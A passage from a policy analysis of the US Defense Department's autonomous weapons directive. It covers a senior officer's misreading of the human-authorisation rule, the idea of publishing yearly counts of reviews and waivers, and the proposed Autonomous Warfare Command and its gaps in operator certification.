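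Practice can also be stricter than the rule. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on the Pentagon's defences against drones, said that policy required a person to authorise every engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that it has no such requirement. An officer who believes this might reject a defensive weapon that the directive allows, or keep a person in the loop when an attack comes too fast for a person to help. If a senior officer could misread the policy, so could a crew in a hurry. This is another reason to give crews one page of exact limits and leave the directive to headquarters.

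The Department could publish how many senior reviews, refusals and waivers there are each year, and how many weapons it has judged exempt, without revealing how any weapon works. It already has to record each exemption judgement in writing, so counting them would take little extra work. Forty waivers and two reviews in one year would suggest that waivers had become the normal route. These figures would not show whether crews stay within the limits in the field. Checking that would require someone outside the unit to compare mission records with the orders.

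Much of this work may soon pass to a new organisation. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the armed forces' scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon intends to recommend a commander to the president by 7 January. Creating such a command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

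The command could make limits easier to enforce, because one headquarters could track which software version each unit has, collect failure reports and withdraw outdated instructions. The memo also orders work on robotics careers, which might keep operators in their posts long enough to learn a system well. But the command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", meaning to destroy expensive enemy equipment with cheap drones. A headquarters that succeeds by fielding drones quickly has a reason to interpret limits loosely, so the people who test its weapons and investigate its accidents should report to someone outside it.

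The current directive also leaves the new command, which didn't exist in 2023, off the list of organisations that must certify operators and teach them a system's limitations. The list covers the military departments, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command, which buys some of its own equipment. Hegseth wants the new command to have similar "service-like authorities". Unless the revised directive adds it, the command could buy weapons and prepare forces without a clear duty of its own to certify that operators know how to use them.
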